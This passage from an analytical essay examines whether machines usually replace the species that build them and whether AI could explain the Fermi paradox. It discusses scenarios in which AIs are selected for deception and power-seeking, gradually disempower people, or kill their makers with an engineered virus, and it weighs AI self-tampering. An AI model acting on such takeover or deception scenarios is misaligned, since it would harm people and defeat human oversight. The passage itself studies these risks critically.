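Suppose technological species arise at a steady rate, each has a biological phase of length $D_b$, and a share $s$ of them give way to machines that last for a time $D_m$. The other species die out without a successor. Each kind of civilisation is then present in proportion to how many begin and how long they last, so the share that are machines is

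$$\frac{s\,D_m}{D_b + s\,D_m}$$

Suppose the biological phase lasts 500 years, the machine phase lasts 10 million, and only 1 per cent of species give way to machines. Each species then contributes an average of 500 biological years and 100,000 machine years. Machines would therefore make up about 99.5 per cent (100,000/100,500) of the civilisations in existence, even though 99 per cent of species never had a successor.

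The table varies the assumptions. Species in neither of the first two columns die out after 500 years.

| Species that give way to machines | Species that keep control for 10 million years | Machines' share of civilisations at a given time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 99.99% |
| 1% | None | 99.5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | None | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 10% |

Even if we made contact with a machine civilisation, we would learn very little about how often machines replace the species that build them. On the figures in the first two rows, a civilisation picked at random would almost certainly be a machine one whether 90 per cent of species give way or 1 per cent. Shostak's conclusion also depends on biological civilisations being short-lived. As the last two rows show, machines need not be in the majority if a few species keep control of their technology for as long as machines would last.

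Dick's own estimate has the same limitation. He gives the biological phase a thousand years and the machine phase a billion, and concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological. That assumes every civilisation makes the transition. If only 1 per cent did and the rest died out, one in 10,000 would be biological, and nearly all civilisations would still be machines. We need $s$ to predict what will happen to a species that has just acquired computers, but we can't infer it from the lengths of the two phases. To estimate it, we need a reason why control would pass to machines.

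### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, offered one in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's observation that natural selection does not require genes or even living things. It requires three conditions:

- **Variation:** the members of a population differ.
- **Retention:** later members resemble the earlier ones they derive from.
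- **Differential fitness:** some variants leave more successors than others because of their traits.

AI systems can meet all three. Companies build many different systems, base new versions on old ones or copy methods that worked, and keep and spread the versions that do best. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armed forces would then favour AIs that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. For example, a firm that leaves every decision to a human manager would lose to one that lets an AI decide immediately.

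Small advantages add up quickly under selection. If variant A leaves $w_A$ copies per generation and variant B leaves $w_B$, then A's share $p_n$ after $n$ generations satisfies

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{w_A}{w_B}\right)^n$$

A variant that starts at one in 1,000 of the population and leaves 5 per cent more copies than its rival each generation reaches half the population after about 142 generations. At 25 years per generation, as in humans, that takes about 3,500 years. If developers replaced their systems every month, the same spread would take about 12 years.

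This calculation applies to any trait that helps a system spread, but Hendrycks needs the more specific claim that the traits that spread are bad for people. Domestic animals are a counterexample. Breeders selected dogs for tameness over thousands of years, and the tame ones multiplied. If customers and regulators decide which AIs multiply, they can favour honest and obedient ones. Hendrycks's worry is more convincing when the people choosing can't see the trait they care about, since a system that only appears honest will do as well as one that is. It is also more convincing when those people are under pressure. An army that expects to lose a war without autonomous weapons may use them even if it distrusts them.

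The case for retention is also weaker for AI than for biology, because engineers can change a system's goals from one version to the next. If they could reliably remove a harmful trait each time, selection could not make that trait more common over successive versions.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four co-authors, argues that people could be disempowered without any AI seeking power. In the paper's account, economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they cannot work without people. Companies have to pay workers and please customers, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute for human work and judgement, institutions depend less on people, which weakens one of their main reasons to treat people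 well.

Oil-funded states roughly illustrate the mechanism. Many political scientists think a government funded by oil can ignore its citizens more easily than one that has to tax them, although they dispute how strong the effect is. An automated economy could make it similarly easy for every government to ignore its citizens.

Kulveit and co-authors expect that as people lose influence in one area, they will lose it in others too. If AI-run companies earn most of the money, they can pay for lobbying that shapes the law. If people get most of their news and companionship from AI systems, those systems shape what people ask of politicians. At each step people may be acting sensibly, because a firm or state that refused to automate would fall behind. People could end up with no practical way to change course even if no machine ever seized power.

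Human influence may not depend so heavily on human work. Pensioners keep their votes and savings after they stop working, and people could in principle own the machines and live on the profits. But pensioners live in societies where others still work, vote and serve in the police. Property is worth something only while courts and police enforce it, and in a fully automated state the courts and police would be machines too. A better objection is that AI which faithfully served its users could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise against it. That might well work if people acted early, while institutions still needed them. No society has gone through anything like this, so the argument rests on partial parallels and on reasoning about incentives.

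### Sutton's four premises

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes further and calls succession inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
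2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he had given much the same list at a conference that September. The abstract of a later talk, Sutton's *The future of AI* (2026), again describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe".

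The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gave each a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about a 66 per cent chance, which is high enough to call replacement usual but far too low to call it inevitable.

The second and third premises probably hold for a civilisation that keeps doing research for thousands of years. The fourth is more doubtful. Among people, power depends on numbers, money, alliances and inheritance as well as intelligence, and Sutton told Patel that most of humanity has little say over who controls nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might differ from us far more than people differ from each other, which would make the human evidence less relevant but would not give us better evidence.

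People could change the situation that Sutton's first premise describes, but he does not want them to. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he urged listeners to resist calls for centralised control of AI, because central authorities might abuse their power and would stifle cooperation. This may be good advice, but following it also makes his first premise more likely to stay true. Believing that the outcome is inevitable can have the same effect. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory who thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence and that permanent human disempowerment would follow. One anonymous remark doesn't show how common this view is, but anyone who holds it has little reason to attempt restraint.

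For other species, the premises are guesses about politics as well as technology. A species that already had a world government when it invented computers would not satisfy the first premise.

### What happened to the Neanderthals

Sutton and Patel also mention the most popular historical comparison, which likens humans and their machines to Neanderthals and modern humans. Modern humans replaced a related human population that had no part in creating them, although Sutton speaks loosely of Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. The two lineages separated more than half a million years ago, and modern humans evolved in Africa while Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia.

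Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans in Europe for perhaps a few thousand years. Bostrom's suggestion that better tools hastened their end is plausible, but researchers have not settled on a cause. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, but their populations were small and scattered. The genome of one woman from the Altai mountains shows that her parents were as closely related as half-siblings. Unstable climate and new diseases may also have contributed. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa typically get around 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, so some Neanderthals were absorbed into the population that replaced them.

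Two modelling studies tested whether Neanderthals could have disappeared without modern humans having any advantage over them. In 2017 Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman simulated two equally capable populations, with repeated migration out of Africa, and found that the migrants eventually replaced the Neanderthals by chance. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues found that inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and random swings in births and deaths could have ended very small Neanderthal populations without any competition. Neither study proves that modern humans had no advantage, but they do mean that the Neanderthals' disappearance alone is poor evidence of one.

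In models of this kind, if two groups are equally capable and chance decides which of them holds each territory, each group's probability of ending up with all the territory equals the share it started with. A group that outnumbered its neighbours ten to one would therefore replace them 91 per cent of the time. The comparison may apply to machines because they could come to outnumber people whether or not they were more intelligent. A computer can duplicate a program in minutes, while a human child takes two decades to grow up.

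### Does greater intelligence drive others extinct?

In a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues rejected the general claim that more intelligent species drive less intelligent ones extinct. They know of no case apart from those caused by humans, and there are cases of the reverse. In the Late Devonian, the rapid spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction that removed about three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

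They list three ways one species can eliminate another: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment so that it can no longer live there. They argue that AI does none of these on its own. It depends on us for electricity, chips and networks and could not maintain itself without us, so they think a superintelligence would have reason to keep us alive, just as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen.

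The Devonian example shows that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence is harmless. Richards and colleagues set aside humans, who are a large exception. We have driven other species extinct in all three of the ways they list, and our intelligence is a large part of why we could. We are also the only technological species on record, so human-caused extinctions may be a better guide to powerful machines than the rest of the fossil record, although one species is a very small sample. The objection does refute the rule that the more intelligent species always wins. Succession, as defined here, can also happen without extinction, as with chimpanzees, which still exist although people decide what happens to their forests.

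### Will machines remain tools?

The point about dependence is stronger as a description of the present than as a prediction. Richards and colleagues accept that it would fail if mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making were all automated. They think that such automation is a long way off, because robotics advances more slowly than software, and that people could intervene at each step towards it.

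If so, dependence delays succession by however long automation takes. For a species that might last millions of years, even a delay of a few centuries makes little difference to the usual outcome unless the species uses the time to secure lasting control. The checkpoints also help only if people are willing to stop at them, and those who carried on past each one would gain cheaper goods or a military advantage.

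The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, likewise thinks an AI would have no need to get rid of people, because they are so useful to it. But usefulness protects a population only until something else does the job more cheaply. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million in 1960, after engines had taken over most of their work. Unlike horses, people can see the substitute coming and respond with laws and votes, which is why the checkpoints matter.

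Dougan gives a different reason to think machines will always be tools. He argues that they will not become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. The absence of visible colonisation is weak evidence for this, because it has many other possible explanations, including that nobody is there to build the machines. Consciousness also seems to be the wrong test, since a factory that mined its own materials and built copies of itself could outlast its makers without experiencing anything. The relevant test is whether machines can maintain themselves and pursue goals without people, and engineers could build such machines deliberately or by accident.

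### Can a species keep control?

Coordination is the most direct answer to Hendrycks and to Kulveit and co-authors, since both arguments rely on competition. In the calculation above, a variant with a 5 per cent advantage took over. A rule that cut its reproduction by 5 per cent would turn that advantage into a slight disadvantage, and its share would then shrink. Regulators would only need to make dangerous systems reliably less successful than safe ones, not eliminate them all. A single system powerful enough to seize control would be an exception, because it would not need to spread by selection.

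Humanity's record of this kind of restraint is mixed. Countries that agreed on little else phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Controls on AI would be harder to keep than the ozone agreement if the forbidden systems were very profitable and easy to hide, but easier if building them took rare chips and a lot of electricity.

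Restraint would also have to last. Handover to machines can be treated as a hazard in the same way as self-destruction, and the two compete. If the annual chance of an irreversible handover is $h_s$ and that of self-destruction is $h_d$, and neither ever changes, the share of species that end in succession is

$$\frac{h_s}{h_s + h_d}$$

If species face a constant annual risk of 0.1 per cent of handing over control to machines and 0.3 per cent of destroying themselves, a quarter eventually give way to machines and the rest destroy themselves. If they eliminated the risk of self-destruction but not the risk of handover, all would eventually give way. But if the handover risk started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, and nothing else threatened them, only about 13 per cent would ever give way. Whether succession is usual therefore depends on whether species get better at controlling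 their machines faster than the machines get harder to control. Nobody has measured either trend for more than a few years, or anywhere other than Earth.

A species might bring the handover risk close to zero by using machines it can trust to police the rest. The policing system would then hold most of the power, and a mistake in its design or a takeover by a small group could be permanent. Sutton's warning about central authority applies especially to this case.

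### Merging with machines

A handover is harder to define if people become machines themselves. Dick describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people will willingly have their brains scanned and live on as software. Sutton's conclusion also includes "augmented humans" as possible successors, so it could be entirely correct even if no separate machine species took over. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) distinguishes people who want AI to inherit the world in humanity's place from those who reject that and want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres objects to both because the biological species would give way in either case.

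In this report, succession happens when the biological founders no longer have control. Someone with an implant that improves her memory still counts as a biological founder, but a society made up entirely of uploaded minds has undergone succession, even if all of them remember their biological lives. It would also be reasonable to count the uploaded minds as founders who survived in a new form. That definition would lower the estimated share of species that are replaced, but it would not change any prediction about what happens to them.

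Uploaded minds would still be subject to selection, because copies can vary, resemble their originals and multiply at different rates. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagined an economy of uploaded minds in which employers keep copying the most productive workers, until most of the population descends from fewer than a thousand people. Those workers would be human in origin, but which of them multiplied would depend on competition, and someone who uploaded to keep a say in the future might never be copied again.

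## Could AI explain why no other civilisation is visible?

Even if most technological species gave way to machines, that would not explain why we see no other civilisations, because machines could spread through space at least as well as their makers. AI can be a late filter only if it stops its makers from expanding and then does not visibly expand itself.

### Garrett's argument

The best-known case for AI as the filter is *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), by Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at Jodrell Bank. Garrett assumes that technological civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that each develops AI early in its history. He describes two ways AI could destroy them. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, rival groups may hand weapons and military decisions to AI, whose very fast decisions could turn a limited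 conflict into a nuclear war. Later, a superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus. He doubts that it would merge with them instead, because living bodies need constant upkeep and soon wear out.

A species with settlements on several planets would be safer. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could survive and learn from the mistake, and a remote outpost could test new systems without endangering everyone. But Garrett expects AI to advance much faster than space settlement. Software can improve with few physical constraints, while space travel needs a lot of energy, suitable materials and protection from a harsh environment. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. If every species develops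 the two technologies in this order, the disaster strikes while it still lives on only one planet.

He concludes that a civilisation remains detectable for only 100 to 200 years, which is the $L$ of the Drake equation. For the astronomical terms he uses a product of about 0.1, and for the three terms that cover life, intelligence and technology another 0.1. This gives

$$N \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

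or one or two civilisations in the galaxy at a time. Garrett considers this consistent with the failure of radio searches, since today's large telescopes see only a tiny part of the sky at once and a civilisation like ours leaks little radio.

Mark Bailey, of the US National Intelligence University, had also proposed AI as the filter in 2023. He objected to an early filter because it would make the Earth exceptional, contrary to the Copernican principle. This is a weak reason to place the filter ahead of us, because it ignores the observation selection effect. Any observers must live on a planet where life got past the early filter, however rare such planets are.

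### What the figures assume

Astronomers have measured the first 0.1 reasonably well, but the second is a guess. Garrett calls it optimistic and says biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the second factor were one in a million, $N$ would be $10^{-7}L$, and the galaxy would typically hold only one civilisation even if civilisations lasted ten million years on average.

Garrett estimates $L$ from how fast he expects AI and space travel to develop, not from the searches. He then checks that the resulting $N$ does not conflict with the searches, but much longer lifetimes would pass the same check. The radio survey he analysed with Mason and Siemion set an upper limit of one star system in 100,000 hosting an extremely powerful transmitter. If that limit applied to the whole galaxy, there could be a million such transmitters, and on Garrett's formula $L$ could be as high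 as 100 million years.

Short lifetimes would certainly keep civilisations from visiting each other. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) compares the volume that civilisations could settle during their spacefaring phase with the size of the galaxy. If they are too rare or too short-lived to fill it, their absence from Earth is no paradox. We can apply this test to Garrett's formula. A civilisation that expands at a speed $v$ for its whole life covers a circle of radius $vL$ in the galaxy's disc, so the civilisations alive together could cover a disc of radius $R$ once

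$$0.01\,L \cdot \pi (vL)^2 = \pi R^2$$

For a radius of 50,000 light years and a speed of a tenth of the speed of light, $L$ is about 29,000 years. A civilisation that lasted 200 years would get no further than 20 light years from home. The lifetime Garrett gives for civilisations is therefore much shorter than it needs to be, provided every civilisation is short-lived.

That proviso is hard to meet, because $L$ is an average. Garrett's formula implies that a new civilisation appears in the galaxy every century, which makes 50 million if that rate has held for five billion years. Suppose one in ten million escapes and lasts a billion years, and the others die after 100 years. $L$ is still only about 200 years, and $N$ is about two. But five civilisations have escaped, and any of them could have filled the galaxy many times over. His values of $L$ and $N$ are therefore compatible with a galaxy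 that machines or settlers took over long ago.

AI could explain why we see no other civilisations only if it kept almost all of them from expanding visibly. The table shows the largest share of civilisations that could expand visibly while leaving a 50% chance that we would see none. It assumes that every galaxy produces civilisations at Garrett's rate.

| Region | Civilisations so far | Largest share that could expand visibly |
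|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 50 million | 1 in 72 million |
| The 18,600 galaxies behind Huang and colleagues' waste-heat limit | 930 billion | 1 in 1.3 trillion |
| 100 billion galaxies in the observable universe | $5 \times 10^{18}$ | 1 in $7 \times 10^{18}$ |

The number in the last row is too high, because we see distant galaxies as they were billions of years ago. Even so, an explanation that barely works for one galaxy can fail badly when applied to many.

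For AI to explain why no other civilisation is visible, an AI disaster would have to come before secure settlement of other planets almost every time. Suppose a species has a fixed chance each year of an AI disaster and a fixed chance of becoming secure on several planets, and the disaster is a thousand times more likely. About one species in a thousand would still become secure first, which would make 50,000 species in the Milky Way.

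AI may also speed up settlement, as Garrett himself expects. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a preprint by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev, points to SpaceX's plans for up to a million satellites that would run AI data centres in orbit. These commercial ambitions may come to little, but they show how demand for AI can pay for industry in space. However, if Thorstad is right that settlements offer little protection from misaligned AI, Garrett overrates the safety they provide.

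### The visibility objection

Katja Grace raised a more basic objection in 2010, long before Garrett's paper. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, she pointed out that if an AI escaped human control and reshaped the reachable universe to suit its goals, our star would have passed the entire Great Filter. If the same thing had happened elsewhere in our part of the universe, we should see the results, or not exist. Hanson made the same point that year, and so did a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong titled *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI").

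A short formula shows what the objection requires. Let $k$ be the share of technological species that keep control of their future and $s$ the share that give way to machines that last. The rest destroy themselves and their machines. If $v_k$ and $v_s$ are the shares of the two lasting groups that expand visibly, the chance that a species leads to a visible expansion is

$$q = k\,v_k + s\,v_s$$

When machines replace a species that would otherwise have kept control, they reduce the number of visible civilisations only if they expand visibly less often than that species would have. If half of the 50 million civilisations in the galaxy gave way to lasting machines, then for the galaxy to look empty, no more than about one machine civilisation in 36 million could expand visibly, even if no species that kept control ever did.

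Garrett says that a post-biological civilisation would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread through the galaxy even if journeys were long and conditions harsh. He treats the absence of such civilisations as further evidence for a filter. But their absence also counts against his account of superintelligence, since an AI that killed its makers with a virus would still have their factories, power stations and rockets. His conclusion mentions the end of both the biological and the post-biological civilisation. He explains how a war could end both, but not why a superintelligence would die after winning.

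The objection applies only to the claim that expansive AI explains the silence, and Garrett's supporters can answer it by describing AIs that do not expand. It doesn't show that an expansive AI can't arise on Earth. If no other species within view ever reached our stage, the sky would be silent however likely a species at our stage was to produce such an AI. *SIA says AI is no big threat* also infers that if an expansive AI lies in our future, the whole filter lies in our past. That is too strong, because one species could get through a severe late filter by luck.

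### Machines that die with their makers

The objection does not apply to the war that Garrett describes. Early AI depends on technicians, chip factories and power stations, so a war that killed everyone would end the machines too. Such a war could credibly kill one species, but AI would mainly affect how easily it starts. Whether anyone survives depends on the weapons and on the climate afterwards. Even if every species fought such a war and only one in a thousand had survivors, 50,000 species in the galaxy could rebuild, knowing what had gone wrong. Some species might also avoid the war altogether, perhaps because their planet lacked accessible uranium.

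An AI might also kill its makers before it could manage without them. If a virus designed with its help wiped out the people who run the electricity grid, the AI's computers would soon stop. An AI that could plan well and cared about its future would wait until it could look after itself. This danger therefore comes from an AI that lacks foresight, doesn't care whether it survives, or acts on the orders of someone who doesn't.

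The dangerous period ends when machines can run their own industry. Ivliev lists what they would need in order to do this in space and spread from there:

- planning and risk management without constant human supervision
- robots that can build, maintain and repair things
- the ability to process local ice, metals and rock
- factories off the planet for at least some critical parts, including computer components
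- computers and archives that run for centuries
- probes with a reasonable chance of reaching another star

He guesses that humanity might reach this stage in 50 to 200 years, though he says nobody can predict it with confidence. Machines that could sustain themselves only on Earth might come sooner.

If species were exposed to this danger for 200 years, the hazard rate would have to average about 9 per cent a year for only one in 72 million to survive. If the exposure lasted 50 years, the rate would have to average about 36 per cent a year. An average of 1 per cent a year for 200 years would be a terrible risk, but about 13.5 per cent of species would survive it, which is nearly seven million in our galaxy. The hazard would also have to be very high for every species, because a small group of more careful ones could account for all the survivors.

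A machine could also outlive its makers for a while and then break down, perhaps because of a flaw in its goals. In the discussion of *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (Raiden, 2016), Alexey Turchin replied that an AI might build self-replicating probes before it broke down. If the probes copied themselves exactly and never evolved, they could keep spreading long after the AI had stopped. To explain why we see no one, the breakdown therefore has to come after the AI has destroyed its makers and before its first successful launch. If it came while the makers were still alive, they could repair the fault and try again.

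### Machines with nothing to gain from space

Many goals are easier to achieve with more matter and energy, which is the usual reason to expect a powerful AI to expand. But some goals can be fully achieved with limited resources. For example, an AI whose only goal was to set a number in its own memory to the highest possible value could do so with a single computer, and might have no use for other stars.

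Any sufficiently capable machine might find a way to satisfy its goals by tampering with itself. This explanation of the silence has an advantage over most others, because a cause that lies in the nature of intelligence could operate on every planet, whatever its biology and politics. But nobody has shown that all such machines would do this, and even one that did might want to protect its computer from asteroids, power failures and rivals for billions of years. It could therefore have good reason to control its surroundings, and perhaps to send out probes to watch for threats.

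A species would also build more than one AI. If a thousand laboratories made systems with different goals, a system with no goals in space would explain why we see no other civilisation only if it prevented all the others from expanding. If it just confined its activity to its own memory, another system or the makers could take over and expand.

Ivliev discusses two related proposals about computation. The "transcension hypothesis" holds that advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computing, instead of outward into space. Under the "aestivation hypothesis", they wait. The least energy needed to erase one bit of information is

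$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At a hundredth of the temperature, the same energy therefore pays for 100 times as many erasures, so a civilisation that valued computation might do little until the universe had cooled. Critics dispute the physics of this proposal and point to the cost of delay.

Neither proposal gives a civilisation much reason to leave the rest of the galaxy alone. Ivliev argues that a civilisation that turned inward would still want copies of its work elsewhere in case of disaster. A civilisation that planned to compute later would lose fuel to burning stars while it waited, and would have to stop others from taking what was left. Some civilisations might consider these losses unimportant, but nearly all would have to for either proposal to explain why we see none.

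### Popov's rational restraint

Sergei Popov, a Russian astrophysicist, suggested in the newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026 that AI may stop expansion without harming anyone. As Ivliev summarises the argument, civilisations eventually become too complex for their founders to manage, so they leave more and more strategic decisions to AI. If the main reason to settle the galaxy is prestige, romance or some other irrational motive, rational AI advisers will recommend against it. Ivliev traces part of the idea to Rudolf Albrecht, who argued in 1988 that the technology needed to settle space could change people's motives for going, and that people might become passengers in systems they had built.

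Hanson objected that nothing explained why all civilisations would outgrow expansion. Popov offers a common cause, since every civilisation might come to rely on AI, and good reasoning is presumably much the same everywhere. But good reasoning helps an agent achieve its goals without determining what they are. A rational adviser would tell a civilisation that wanted glory to stay at home only if glory were easier to achieve there. If the civilisation wanted to preserve life, study other planets or have more descendants, the same adviser might recommend going into space.

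Ivliev puts this reply in terms of cost and benefit. Let $p$ be the chance, per billion years, that a disaster ends a civilisation that has no backup elsewhere. Let $V$ be the value that the civilisation places on the survival of itself and its heritage, and $c$ the cost of a backup programme as a share of its energy budget. Sending backups is then rational if

$$pV > c$$

He argues that $c$ is tiny. A 10-kilogram probe at one per cent of the speed of light carries about $4.5 \times 10^{13}$ joules of kinetic energy, roughly what a square kilometre of solar collector near the Earth receives in nine hours. A civilisation that used $10^{16}$ watts could launch one every year with about one part in seven billion of its energy. This leaves out inefficiency and the energy needed to slow the probe at its destination, but the total could be thousands of times higher and still be a small share of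 the civilisation's energy.

The inequality also leaves out two reasons to stay at home. The backup might not work, since a 10-kilogram archive may be unable to restart a civilisation. It could also be dangerous, because a machine sent to another star might change its goals and return as a rival, and a message to correct it would take years or centuries to arrive. An AI that cared above all about keeping control could rationally refuse to send copies of itself anywhere.

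This seems a better reason for restraint than the absence of romance, and it would apply even to an AI that valued its own survival very highly. It wouldn't restrain every AI, though. One that feared rivals might occupy nearby systems before anyone else could, using simple machines that were unlikely to change. Some civilisations might also keep their AI as an adviser and overrule it. Popov's account could well describe many civilisations, but Ivliev is right that it fails if there are even a few exceptions over billions of years.

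### Ivliev's quiet expansion

Ivliev expects machines to expand quietly. The probes would be small, hibernate for long periods, rarely send messages and use little of the material they found. They might carry genomes, embryos or libraries as well as instruments. He estimates that about 10,000 star systems lie within 100 light years, so a civilisation could send one probe to each by launching one a year for 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

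On this account, the lack of waste heat from other galaxies would not show that technological species fail. But Ivliev argues that once machines can run their own industry in space, expansion takes so few resources and is so useful that some civilisation would have sent probes to the solar system. Since nobody has found any, he infers that no old civilisation within reach of us passed that threshold. He mentions misaligned AI, poor governance of technology and the difficulty of building industry off the planet as ways a species might fail before then. He places the barrier slightly later than Garrett, who puts it at or before superintelligence.

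The inference from an apparently empty solar system is weak. Ivliev accepts that searches for artefacts are underdeveloped and that a small, inactive machine could be very hard to detect. The best global surveys of the Moon show details down to roughly half a metre, and we know far less about the surfaces of most asteroids. A 10-kilogram probe could be lying on any of them. If quiet expansion is as hard to detect as he says, we have hardly begun to test whether it happened.

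He also applies different standards to quiet expansion and to restraint. Against Popov, he says that civilisations have different values and that one expansionist exception could fill a large region. By the same reasoning, one civilisation that didn't expand quietly could cover a galaxy in solar collectors. Quiet expansion can explain the absence of visible expansion across thousands of galaxies only if nearly every civilisation that spreads does so quietly, or if very few civilisations spread.

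Even a civilisation that chose to be quiet might not stay that way. Ivliev assumes that it could limit how many copies its probes made and shut any of them down. But across 10,000 light years, a query and its answer would take 20,000 years. If one probe in a billion lost its limit on copying and passed the fault on, its descendants would multiply while the other probes stayed at their permitted numbers. Carl Sagan and William Newman gave a similar warning in 1983, comparing uncontrolled replicators to an infection and suggesting that wise civilisations would never build them. A civilisation could send probes that don't replicate, or use good error correction to make such faults extremely rare. But if its probes did replicate, staying quiet would depend on every lineage keeping its limits for millions of years.

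### When AI could be a late filter

Several of these mechanisms could together explain why we see no other civilisation. Suppose AI-driven war destroys 999 species in 1,000, and every survivor gives way to machines. For us to see none, at most one in 72,000 of the machine civilisations could expand visibly, instead of one in 72 million. This makes it somewhat easier to believe that machines have a universal tendency not to expand visibly. However, the tendency has to cover every survivor of the war, and species that learned from the war to keep their machines under control might not share it.

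AI would have much less to explain if few species ever reached our stage. With only five predecessors, as in the earlier example, it would be unsurprising to see no other civilisations even if each had a one-in-ten chance of expanding. An AI danger that stopped nine species in ten could then be part of the reason we see nobody. But the main reason would be whatever had kept the number of predecessors down to five, and Garrett's figure of one new civilisation every century would be far too high.

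AI could therefore be the main late filter only if many species developed it, almost none kept control and went on to expand, and the machines almost always died, stayed at home or spread without visible effects. A general fact about capable machines could produce such uniform outcomes more easily than politics could. Researchers might find evidence of such a fact on Earth, for instance if every very capable system people built stopped pursuing goals in the outside world. That evidence would apply to other species only if their machines worked much like ours.

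Searches of the solar system could also help. Ivliev recommends looking for artefacts on the Moon and asteroids and in stable orbits, including the regions where Trojan asteroids share a planet's path around the Sun. He says that finding nothing in searches sensitive enough to detect weak traces would strengthen the case that few civilisations reach self-sustaining industry in space. That result would fit AI disasters and a rare origin of life equally well. Finding an old machine would show that at least one civilisation had got far enough to send it, though perhaps not whether that civilisation's founders were still in charge at the time.

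## Does our own existence make a future failure more likely?

We can't tell from telescopes, fossils and models of risk how much of the filter lies ahead. Some philosophers think there is further evidence in the fact that we exist and live at this stage of a civilisation's history rather than a much later one. To use this evidence, we need a rule for how strongly a person's existence supports one hypothesis over another, and the two main candidates lead to different conclusions.

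### Two rules and a coin toss

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in a chosen reference class, such as all humans. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you should favour a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in your situation it predicts.

Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* illustrates SIA with an example from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in rooms 1 to 10; if tails, he creates 1,000 people and puts them in rooms 1 to 1,000. Suppose one of these people knows all this and later learns that she is in room 7.

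Under SSA she starts at 50 per cent for heads, because she is a random member of whichever group exists. Under SIA she starts at about 1 per cent, because tails creates 100 times as many people she might be. Learning that she is in room 7 then multiplies the odds on heads by 100 under both rules, because her chance of being in that room is one in 10 after heads and one in 1,000 after tails.

| Rule | Chance of heads before she learns the number | Chance of heads after |
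|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

Both rules have odd consequences. Under SSA, a low room number is enough to make her almost certain how a fair coin landed. SIA gives the natural answer once she knows her room number, but before then, when all she knows is that she exists, it makes her almost certain that the coin landed tails.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument uses your place in the order of human births in the same way as the room number. Brandon Carter, who also devised the hard-steps model, thought of it in the early 1980s, and Leslie developed it. About 110 billion people have lived so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. The chance that a random human is among the first 110 billion is 55 per cent in the first case and 0.055 per cent in the second. Our early position therefore multiplies the odds on the smaller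 total by 1,000. Someone who had given that total a 1 per cent probability should raise it to 91 per cent.

The argument doesn't identify a danger, and its result depends on the starting probability. If the starting probability had been one in a million, it would rise only to 0.1 per cent.

In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version that needs no starting probability. He assumed that we observe humanity at a random moment in its lifetime. If $r$ is the fraction of the lifetime that has passed, there is a 95 per cent chance that $r$ lies between 0.025 and 0.975. The ratio of future to past is $(1-r)/r$, so with the same confidence

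$$\frac{1}{39} < \frac{\text{future}}{\text{past}} < 39$$

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so Gott's reasoning gives it between 7,700 and 11.7 million more years. He first used this reasoning in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave the wall a 50 per cent chance of lasting between a third of its age and three times its age, or about 2.7 to 24 more years, and it fell after 20.

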